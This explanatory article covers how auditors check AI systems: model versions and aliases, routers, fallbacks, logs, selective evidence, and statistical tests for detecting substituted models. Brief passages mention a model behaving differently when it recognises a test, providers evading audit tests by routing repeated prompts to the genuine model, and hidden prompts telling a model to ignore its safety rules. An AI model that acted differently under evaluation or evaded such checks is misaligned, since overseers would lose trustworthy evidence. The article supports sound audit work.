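# Auditability of AI systems: unknown versions, hidden components, missing logs and selective evidence

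## What does an auditor need to know about an AI system?

An audit of an AI system is an independent, evidence-based check of a stated claim about that system. The claim may concern accuracy, bias, security, compliance with a law, or anything else that can be checked. The auditee is the organisation whose system or practice the auditor examines. Some companies have internal audit teams, which work mostly on improving products and whose results seldom become public. Regulators, accredited firms, academics and journalists conduct external audits. A well-known example is ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, a program that the American justice system used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica found bias against defendants of colour.

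Definitions of "audit" vary slightly. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe an audit as a systematic and independent evaluation, usually against existing standards. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a recent textbook that also includes claims and expectations among the things an auditor may check. He prefers "evaluation" or "assurance" to "audit" for a product team's review of its own work.

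Auditability is the degree to which a system and its records allow an audit to reach a reliable conclusion. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from transparency and explainability, which people often confuse with it. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available. Explainability means that people can understand how the system produces its outputs. An auditor can do without much of either. For example, an auditor can count how often a model's answers are wrong without understanding why it produced them. A system can also be transparent but hard to audit. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that define it) but the firm using the model keeps no record of its answers to customers, nobody can audit those answers.

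Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, borrow the related notion of "reviewability" from English administrative law, where courts generally examine whether a public body followed a proper process rather than whether the outcome was right. They want organisations to keep correct, complete and representative records, from the commissioning of a system through to its investigation. A partial record can mislead an investigator, but recording everything can hide the relevant part. They also describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people who build and run a system don't think to record what a reviewer will later need. In "intentional opacity", an organisation conceals the details of a process for commercial reasons. As an example of information withheld on such grounds, they cite the case of an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system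 calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to another company and was its protected intellectual property.

Suppose a city council runs an assistant on its website that answers questions about housing benefit, a payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent. The council rents the underlying language model from a commercial provider and claims that at most 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong. An auditor draws 400 questions at random from those that residents ask, puts them to the assistant, checks the answers against the benefit rules and finds 12 wrong, or 3%. If the true error rate were 5%, 400 questions would produce 20 errors on average, and only about 4 audits in 100 would find 12 or fewer. This looks like decent support for the council's claim, but whether the result for these 400 answers applies to the assistant in general depends on what produced them.

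### One request and the parts behind it

Suppose a resident asks whether her benefit changes now that her son has turned eighteen. The council's software sends the question and a model name to an endpoint, the network address at which the provider serves a model. The name may belong to a snapshot, a released version that the provider says it will not change. Or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias "gpt-5.6" points to a model called gpt-5.6-sol, and the alias "chat-latest" pointed to four successive snapshots between 5 May and 6 August 2026. An auditor can't reliably tell an alias from a snapshot by the form of its name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot.

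A request may next pass through a router, a component that decides which model answers it. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, described one in a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced. When a conversation touched on a sensitive or emotional topic, ChatGPT could switch to another model for a single message and then switch back. OpenAI's 2026 help pages still provide for automatic switching for safety reasons. Heavy use can also trigger a switch. In March 2026, OpenAI made a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the stand-in for GPT-5.4 Thinking once paying users reached their usage limit. These are features of a consumer product, but a council, or the contractor who built its website, could also run a router that sends short questions to a cheaper model.

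The council sends the model a system prompt along with the resident's question. This is a set of instructions that accompanies every request and that the resident usually never sees. The instructions might be to answer only from official guidance and to send anyone with an appeal under way to the benefits office. The model then computes probabilities for each next piece of text and the serving software samples from them, so the same question can get different answers. The answer also depends on settings, such as how much reasoning the model does first.

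Tools give a model information and abilities that its weights lack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the company's flagship model, lists ten tools that developers can attach, including web search, file search and a code interpreter. The most important tool for the council is a search over the current benefit rules. If an employee uploads last year's rates by mistake, the assistant will quote wrong amounts even though the model and the system prompt have not changed.

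Several of Anthropic's models run with safety classifiers, separate programs that can block a request before or during the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a customer can have a second model, called a fallback model, answer after such a block. The response then includes the name of the model that served it and a marker at the point of the handover. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those responses still include the model's name but have no handover marker, so software that looks only for the marker will miss them. Even a council's housing assistant could set off a classifier, because one category covers requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer, and that request can be in the system prompt. A council that asks for full reasoning with every answer could therefore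 cause refusals that no resident provoked.

The last item is the log, a record made when an event happens in the system. The council's log might include the question, the answer, the model that produced the answer, the retrieved rules and the time, or it might include only the question and the answer.

An auditor needs more than a model's name, because a system can change while the name stays the same. Anthropic says that it does not change the weights behind a model ID, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and kept the name, which would matter to a resident who photographs a rent letter. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each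 widening of the scope, from a model to a system to several agents at once, adds more sources of variance.

### Five things an audit must establish

Each part in that chain can differ between the auditor's test and the resident's visit, and the log decides how much of the difference anyone can reconstruct. So before a test result can say anything about the claim, the auditor has to answer five questions:

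1. Which version of the model ran?
2. What else was running around it?
3. Did all of it stay the same during the test?
4. What did the log capture?
5. Did the auditor see the whole record?

An auditor first needs to know which version of the model residents use. The website might call the model by an alias while the auditor's test account names a snapshot. If the provider then repoints the alias, residents get a model that the auditor never tested. The 3% error rate still holds for the old model, but the new one may be better or worse. Sometimes two versions serve the public at the same time. If half the residents get a version that errs on 3% of questions and half get one that errs on 9%, the overall rate is 6%. The council's claim is then false, even though an auditor who tested only the first version counted its errors correctly.

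The parts around the model can mislead an auditor in the same way, even when the model version stays fixed. Suppose the main model gets 3% of questions wrong, and a cheaper fallback model, which takes over when the service is busy, answers one question in five and gets 15% of them wrong. Residents then see an error rate of 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 15% = 5.4%, but an auditor who runs the tests overnight gets no answers from the fallback model. Other parts can make the model look worse than it is. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to the Inspect testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that a refusal is normally scored like any other output and typically gets zero, the same as a real failure at the task. An auditor who misses this blames the model for a refusal caused by a filter. Testers can set Inspect to stop with an error at each refusal, and when a fallback model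 answers, Inspect records which one did. Such records depend on the provider disclosing the intervention. WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised for safeguards that altered some answers of its Claude Fable 5 model without notice, and that researchers had objected because the hidden changes could distort evaluations.

Now suppose the provider updates the system after question 200. The auditor finds 2 errors in the first 200 answers and 10 in the last 200. The average error rate is still 3%, with 12 errors in total, but the best guess is that the auditor tested a system with a 1% error rate and then another with a 5% error rate. Only the second is still in service. Ten errors in 200 answers isn't enough evidence to claim that its error rate is at most 5%, because a system with an 8% error rate would make 10 or fewer errors in about 7 out of 100 such audits. The auditor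 needs to know about the update to discard the first 200 answers and test the new version further, and will otherwise report an error rate of 3%.

The log matters most when the auditor wants to check the answers residents received, which are the better evidence of the public's experience. Suppose the council logged questions and answers without dates, and benefit rates changed in April. Among 400 logged answers, the auditor finds 12 that are wrong under either year's rates and 40 that are right under one year's rates but wrong under the other's. The number of errors could be anywhere from 12 to 52, or 3% to 13%. Testing the assistant again today would not narrow that range, because it would not show when each logged answer was sent.

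A good log helps only if the auditor gets all of it. Suppose the council has 430 transcripts, each the full log of one exchange, but hands over only 400, of which 12 (3%) contain wrong answers. An employee had set the other 30 aside as technical faults. If 12 of those also contain wrong answers, the complete count is 24 in 430, or 5.6%. This can happen without anyone lying. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) described most evaluation of commercial models at that time as in-house work, with developers disclosing methods and results selectively.

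Some of these answers are easy to prepare in advance. A configuration manifest, which lists every component and setting in force during a test with its version, answers the first two questions, and a second manifest at the end of the test partly answers the third. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for AI in government, requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability". It suggests measures such as logs that record the system version and every modification, including who made it, on what authority and why. However, the standard lists these items under the words "may include", so each agency decides which of them to log and whether to capture inputs and outputs at all.

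A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) counts this among the limits of testing a finished model. This is a separate problem of validity and would remain even with perfect records.

### Black-box and white-box access

An auditor's access determines how many of the five questions they can answer. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the weights and the internal computation. Casper and colleagues include the right to fine-tune the model (train it further) in white-box access. They also name a third kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

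They give three reasons not to rely on black-box access. Testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only the final output can't study an input or output filter separately from the model. White-box access helps with some of these problems because it allows stronger attacks and fine-tuning, which can bring out harmful abilities that lie dormant in ordinary use. They conclude that an audit report should state what access the auditor had, because readers need to know this to interpret the result.

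Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and lets the auditor choose new tests. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because a minimum need not be sufficient. Cen and Alur also say that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong for a product like the council's assistant. It holds if the auditor's requests pass through the same version, prompt, router, filters and tools as the residents' requests, but black-box access gives the auditor no way to confirm that they do.

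White-box access would not confirm it either. The weights can identify the model, but they don't contain the council's system prompt or the list of transcripts that an employee put aside. Of the three kinds of access, outside-the-box access is the least technical and the most useful for the five questions. The auditee largely decides how much of it outsiders get. For example, OpenAI admitted four assessors in November 2026 on terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged narrower than the company's chief executive had pledged.

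Diakopoulos points out that when an organisation builds on another firm's model, an auditor may need access to both organisations. In the housing case, the council holds the system prompt, the rules database and its own log, while the provider holds the weights, the classifiers and the history of changes to the service. An auditor whose agreement is only with the council can get its full cooperation and still be unable to tell which model answered the resident. Cobbe and colleagues would address this at purchase, by making sure the organisation can have its suppliers audited or compel them to provide information.

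## How can an auditor tell which version was tested?

The council's log may record a model name beside every answer, and the auditor's test record may show the same name. This is weak evidence that both used the same model, because the name is only text that someone's software writes into a reply. The auditor has to find out which model actually produced the answers in each record.

### How a name and a model come apart

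Aliases do the least damage because the provider openly states that the model behind them changes. Still, if an auditor writes only "we tested chat-latest this summer", the model tested could be any of four OpenAI models. The auditor can avoid this by requesting a specific snapshot by name and asking the council to do the same on its website.

Compressed copies are harder to notice. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose weights are public, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and many companies sell access to such models. To save money, a company may quantize the weights, which means storing each number in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. The model may then answer somewhat worse, but its name stays the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined nine companies that sold access to Llama models in summer 2024. Only two disclosed an optimisation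 that changes the outputs. Fireworks AI mentioned a form of caching, and Together.ai mentioned quantization.

A reseller can send some or all of a customer's requests to a cheaper model and still charge for the advertised one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, with the official services. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed measurably from the official models' answers on a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. If the council's contractor buys from such a reseller, the council may not know which model it is paying for.

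Sometimes the tested version already differs from the public one when a model is released. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and cited its second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The votes were real and properly counted, but people were judging an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that nobody could download. Meta released different weights to the public, and LMArena said afterwards that Meta should have made this clearer. When LMArena added the released version to its ranking, it came 32nd.

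Readers can confuse versions of a model even when nobody seems to have meant to mislead them, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that the model finished the attack in 3 out of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (the weights saved at a particular moment of training), which finished in 6 out of 10. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic's partners received the newer checkpoint. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of a public disagreement about the model to the difference between checkpoints. Some people thought Mythos Preview was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5,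 which was about right for the early checkpoint used in some of the benchmarks.

Ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to show that the rise from 3 to 6 successes reflects a real improvement. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally capable. The 9 successes could fall among the 20 attempts in 167,960 ways. In 31,060 of these (18.5%), the first checkpoint gets 3 successes or fewer. It gets 6 or more in another 31,060, which are gaps at least as large in the other direction, so the p-value is about 0.37. With ten attempts each, the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes to bring the p-value below 0.05. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need nearly 50 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of a significant result.

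This doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally capable, and Epoch AI calls the later one much stronger. But the 20 attempts can't separate an effect of the version from luck, so an auditor shouldn't use them to estimate how much the version matters. The choice of checkpoint also affects forecasts. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, Mythos Preview is one of two models that substantially exceeded the institute's earlier trend, in which the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubled every 4.7 months. Anyone who uses such a result in a forecast should know which checkpoint produced it.

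### Hashes, snapshot names and fingerprint fields

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from every byte of a file. If someone changes a single weight, the hash changes, and with a modern formula it is practically impossible to construct a different file with the same hash. So if the hash of the tested weights equals the hash of the released weights, the files are identical. But a match doesn't show that the endpoint loaded that file, or which system prompt and sampling settings it used. A quantized copy has a different hash even if its answers are almost the same. Computing a hash also requires access to the file. Anyone can hash a public Llama model, but for a closed model the provider has to compute the hash, ideally while the auditor watches.

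A dated snapshot name identifies the model the provider has committed to serve. Two auditors can use the name to try to test the same model, and a provider that quietly changes the weights breaks a public commitment. However, auditors still have to trust that the provider is serving the named model. The name is weaker evidence when it comes from a reseller, because the reseller's software can return any name.

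Some providers also return a fingerprint field with each response. OpenAI introduced one, "system_fingerprint", in November 2023. It is a code for the configuration the model runs on, and developers can use it to notice changes that might affect their outputs. If the code changes during a test, the auditor knows that something in the configuration changed, but not what or how much it matters. If the code stays the same, the auditor is relying on the provider's statement that the configuration did too. A reseller could also attach a genuine code to another model's output, because the code is not computed from the answer.

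### Comparing two piles of answers

An auditor who trusts none of these identifiers can study the answers themselves. Asking a model for its name is no use, because models are often wrong about this and a system prompt can dictate the reply. Gao and colleagues instead treat the question as a two-sample problem, a standard problem in statistics. The auditor has two piles of answers and wants to know whether the same source could have produced both. The procedure has five steps:

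1. Choose some prompts and fix the settings, such as the maximum length of an answer.
2. Collect several answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model, called the reference.
3. Collect the same number of answers from the API under test.
4. Compute a number that measures how far apart the two piles are.
5. Work out how large this number gets by chance when both piles come from the same model, and flag the API if the actual number is larger than nearly all of those values.

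For step 4, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a measure of similarity between two answers to the same prompt, and they count the positions at which both answers have the same character. Then

MMD = (average similarity within the reference pile) + (average similarity within the API pile) − 2 × (average similarity between the piles).

Suppose two reference answers agree at 300 positions on average, and so do two API answers. If a reference answer and an API answer also agree at 300 positions on average, the MMD is 300 + 300 − 600 = 0. If they agree at only 250, it is 100. With a finite sample, the estimate is almost never exactly zero, even for identical models, so in step 5 the auditor can mix all the answers, divide them into two random piles, recompute the MMD, and repeat this many times. If only 1 in 100 random divisions gives an MMD at least as large as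 the original one, the p-value is about 0.01.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, this test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected the replacement of one model by another every time, except between Llama models, where it succeeded about three times in four.

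They then tested 31 endpoints at the nine companies and flagged 11: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks AI and Replicate. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. All of Together.ai's endpoints passed, including with the quantization it had disclosed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai.

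A flag doesn't show the cause, which could be quantization, a hidden instruction or a software bug. It also doesn't mean the answers are worse. On a set of programming tasks, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The council's auditor would still have to check answers against the benefit rules.

The method also has a weakness in that it sends the same prompt about ten times. A dishonest provider could notice the repetition and send those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the API only once. They also generate 100 answers to each prompt on their own copy of the model. They score every answer based on how high their copy ranked each of its tokens (the words or parts of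 words that a model produces one at a time), then find where the API's answer falls among the 100 from their copy. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere from first to last, so the 100 positions, one for each prompt, should be spread evenly. If too many cluster at one end, the API is serving something else.

The researchers averaged each method's power over every possible share of substituted requests, from none to all. For a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma-2-9B, their method averaged 0.39, compared with 0.21 for MMD. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, both averaged about 0.05, the false-alarm rate the researchers had chosen, so neither could reliably detect these copies. Hidden system prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages above 0.85. They haven't tested their method against a provider that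 knows exactly how it works.

### Honest providers also differ

Tests like these assume that an honest API behaves exactly like the reference, but two honest companies with the same weights can return different answers. This is partly because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

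A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers, and so how the sums are rounded. The same question can therefore produce slightly different internal results on a busy afternoon than at night. These differences can change the answer even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token and should in theory give the same answer every time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

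In 2025, Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that they got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. So an auditor who gets two different answers at temperature zero can't conclude that they came from different models. The number and type of processors also affect the answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, especially for reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change a long chain of thought. Fixing the order of addition made all the answers identical in one task, but the task took 42 seconds instead of 26, according to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

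Zhu and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind. When they ran the same models on two types of graphics processor, their test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, rather than the expected 5%, and the MMD test reported one in 8% to 14%. MMD also flagged one company's Mistral endpoint in every trial because its answers lacked a leading space, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21%.

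Companies also choose to run the same model differently. One may use 16-bit weights and another 8-bit, and some add a default system prompt or a penalty that discourages the model from repeating itself. The null hypothesis, the assumption that a test tries to reject, then has to be composite, meaning that the API matches at least one of these legitimate configurations rather than a single reference. Gao and colleagues used a small composite null for their 31 endpoints and flagged one only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. If an API does run the 16-bit weights, the chance that it fails both comparisons can't exceed the chance that it fails the 16-bit one, which they set at 1%. A composite null lowers the test's power, because a substitute needs to resemble only one permitted configuration to pass.

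Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October, use a much broader null of 16 to 19 configurations. They start from the observation that an honest change of settings makes all the answers a little more or less surprising to the claimed model, while a substitute that handles a tenth of the requests produces a few very surprising answers among many normal ones. For each answer they compute

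z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it. They adjust the temperature in this calculation until the z-scores of the whole batch balance around zero, which absorbs most honest differences. Then they count the answers with z above 3. They flag the API if this count is higher than honest configurations would normally produce, and the limit ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200.

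On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. Without repetition penalties in the configurations, however, the test raised a false alarm in 27% of audits of one endpoint, which belonged to the model's developer. When a tenth of requests went to a substitute, the test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. But when the answers were long, it almost never detected one substitute, the previous release of the same model served from the developer's own platform. Its power in that case was 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted.

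Under the same broad null hypothesis, the researchers' adapted versions of MMD and the rank-based test had no power to detect 10% substitution. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but the result is plausible because neither of the older tests was designed to ignore so many kinds of legitimate variation.

Whether an alarm is false depends on the claim under audit. An alarm caused by a hidden system prompt is correct if the provider promised the model with nothing added, but false if it promised only the right weights. The auditor should therefore write down which configurations count as the same model before collecting any answers.

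### When only some requests go elsewhere

An auditor can fairly easily catch a provider that answers every request with a different version. If the provider does this for only a share q of requests, the number of answers the auditor needs to detect it grows roughly in proportion to 1/q².

Suppose the auditor gives every answer a score. The claimed model's answers score μ on average and the substitute's score μ + Δ. With a share q going to the substitute, the average for the API is

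(1 − q)μ + q(μ + Δ) = μ + qΔ.

The shift that the auditor is looking for is qΔ, so if q halves, the shift halves. The average of n answers varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. To detect the shift reliably, it has to be some multiple c of this chance variation:

qΔ ≥ cσ/√n, which means n ≥ c²σ² / (q²Δ²).

For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, c is about 2.5. If the two models' average scores differ by one standard deviation (Δ = σ) and the auditor knows μ well, the auditor needs 7 answers when every request goes to the substitute, 25 when half do, about 620 when a tenth do, and about 62,000 when one in a hundred does. The 400 questions in the council's audit would probably miss a contractor who diverts one question in twenty.

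The MMD and the rank-based test behave in the same way. The MMD is the square of a distance that is proportional to q. For the rank-based test, Zhu and colleagues prove that the required sample size is inversely proportional to a squared difference between two distributions. Mixing in a share q of another model multiplies that squared difference by q².

The results in API-TAIL fit the rule well. Under the rule, if q falls from 10% to 5%, four times as many requests should give about the same power. On short answers, halving q and going from 100 to 400 requests changed the power from 0.47 to 0.49 for one substitute, from 0.53 to 0.57 for another and from 0.56 to 0.51 for a third. The rule is only approximate. If a substitute gives answers that the claimed model would almost never give, a handful of them is enough to detect it, and the number of requests needed grows only as 1/q.

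### Closed models have no trusted copy

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need the weights, because the auditor has to run the claimed model. Only the provider can do this for GPT-6 Astra or Claude, so the best available reference is the provider's official endpoint, which the auditor can compare with a reseller's.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tells models apart by their answers to questions about obscure facts. It uses questions to which a particular model keeps giving the same answer, even a wrong one, while other models often answer differently. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gave 126°C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The boiling point of water wouldn't help because most models know it, and if a fact is too obscure, a model guesses differently each time. The auditor collects a few hundred suitable questions from the official endpoint, asks them there again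 to see how often the model contradicts itself, and then asks the reseller the same questions.

The test for Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 224 questions, and the official endpoint gave different answers to about 3 of them (1.3%) when retested. Because that rate could be low by chance, the test assumes the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%, the 99% upper confidence bound. At that rate, an honest reseller would produce 16 or more mismatches less than 5% of the time, so the test flags a reseller with at least 16.

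An audit of 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms flagged 7, of which 6 were advertised as Claude models. Two of the 7 were close to the threshold, and the researchers describe their method as screening rather than proof. In the clearest case, a supposed Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the official model on 48% of questions, while the official model disagreed with itself on 4%. The researchers also compared cheap and expensive tiers at seven platforms, and flagged the cheap version of Opus at five and the expensive version at one.

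The method raised no false alarms in 30 trials with legitimate variation in role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, while MMD raised 29. It can also detect when only some requests go to a substitute, but that share must reach 15% to 55%, depending on the substitute, before the two-round version has a 95% chance of detecting it.

The four tests compare as follows:

| Test | Reference needed | Size of one audit | Reported cost | False alarms |
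|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | Sample of trusted answers | 200–250 requests | Under $1 | Limit set at 1% for the 31 endpoints |
| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | 100 requests | 100 API calls, plus 10,000 answers generated locally | 6–9% between two processor types |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | Weights | 200 requests | Under $0.16, plus 2–8 minutes on one processor | At most 6.9% on 26 endpoints |
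| KBF (Fang and colleagues) | Official endpoint | About 100–700 questions, ten per request | Up to $0.67, plus the cost of finding the questions (about $7 for six models) | None in 44 retests |

Zero false alarms in 44 retests is a good result, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of 6% would still produce it about 7% of the time.

An identity test is affordable at these prices, but access might be an obstacle. The council's system prompt tells the assistant to answer only from official guidance, so it may refuse to discuss boiling points. The auditor would need to query the endpoint behind the website, and to do so from the council's own account because a reseller could treat a new customer differently.

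For a closed model, even a perfect match shows only that the reseller's endpoint behaves like the official one. If the provider serves everyone a compressed model, both endpoints will serve it and the test will find no difference. Auditors also can't confirm that the official endpoint runs the checkpoint described in the provider's safety documents, because they have nothing independent to compare it with. *Real Money, Fake Models* similarly warns that a pass on an MMD test covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that the seller serves the right model.

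The problem is worse for tests done before release, because outsiders usually can't query the old checkpoint after the provider replaces it. An evaluator in AISI's position could give the checkpoint a fixed set of prompts during the test, save the answers, and compare them with the public endpoint's answers to the same prompts after release. A difference would show that the public endpoint doesn't behave as the tested checkpoint did, though the cause could be a new system prompt rather than new weights. If the answers match, the evaluator still can't say that the weights are the same without a hash or a technical proof of which model ran. Comparing answers from two dates in the same way can also reveal a change in a live service.

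## What if the system changes during the audit?

The council's audit of 400 questions might take two weeks, and the assistant can change on any of those days. If a share w of the questions reaches the system before the change and the rest reach it afterwards, the audit measures

measured error rate = w × (old rate) + (1 − w) × (new rate).

In the earlier example of an update after question 200, this gives 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%, which is probably wrong for both systems.

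How easily an auditor can work out w depends on the kind of change. An announced update comes with a date, so the auditor can sort the answers into old and new. A silent update has no public date to sort by. An infrastructure fault, such as requests going to the wrong server, may affect only some requests, so normal and faulty answers are mixed throughout the test. An emergency measure is temporary, so the system may be back to normal by the time anyone reads the report.

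Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see without a corresponding public disclosure. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier or a routing rule counts even if the model's weights stay the same. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers can request by a fixed name, and only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently points to. DeepSeek has offered the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while pointing it to several successive versions of the model. An auditor who relied on the name alone would have missed an upgrade that the company recorded in its changelog.

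### A changed habit or a lost ability?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first version of the study found that GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number is prime had fallen from 98% to 2%, as Confino (2023) reported in the Fortune article *Over just a few months*.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. On such a list, a model that always answers "prime" gets full marks and one that always answers "composite" gets zero, even if neither can tell whether a number is prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's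 behaviour had changed, but that the study gave no evidence that it had become less able.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own. On the balanced list, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, which fits the objection well. The March accuracy fits less well, because Narayanan and Kapoor had described all the versions as equally bad. This is probably partly because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of those have a factor below 30, and a model can get many of them right just by checking whether the number is even.

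Much of the fall also came from a change in how the model responded to the prompt, which asked it to think step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638.3 characters, but the June version's averaged 3.9. When the researchers dropped the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to 9.

Whether a change in the assistant's usual answers matters depends on the claim being audited. The council claims that few of the assistant's answers are wrong, so new wrong answers would count against that claim even if the assistant could still answer correctly. If the claim were about the model's capabilities, the auditor would have to try other prompts before reporting a decline.

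These researchers knew which snapshot gave each answer, so they could see that GPT-4 was 34 points ahead of GPT-3.5 in March and 25 points behind in June. GPT-3.5 had improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. If an auditor had used an alias and the provider had switched versions halfway through, the auditor would have measured about 68% for GPT-4 and 63% for GPT-3.5, and concluded that the two models were about equally good at this task.

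### Faults that reach only some requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One began on 5 August, when the company started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August to balance the load between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

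The other two faults came from changes deployed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors in code. The other was a compiler bug that sometimes made the system drop the most probable next token.

Suppose the council's assistant had run on Sonnet 4, with an error rate of 3% normally and 20% on misrouted requests. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would have been 3.1%. In the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, it would have been 0.84 × 3% + 0.16 × 20% = 5.7%. The council's claim that the error rate was at most 5% would have been true in mid-August and false for at least an hour on 31 August, under the same model name.

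The routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. An auditor is therefore more likely to detect the fault by asking each question in a separate conversation. If 0.8% of conversations go to the wrong server and stay there, 400 questions have a 4% chance of missing the fault completely when each has its own conversation, but an 85% chance when they are grouped into 20 conversations of 20 questions. The misrouting rate also varied by platform. On Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon sells access to the same model, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

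Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, although it could inspect its own servers. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

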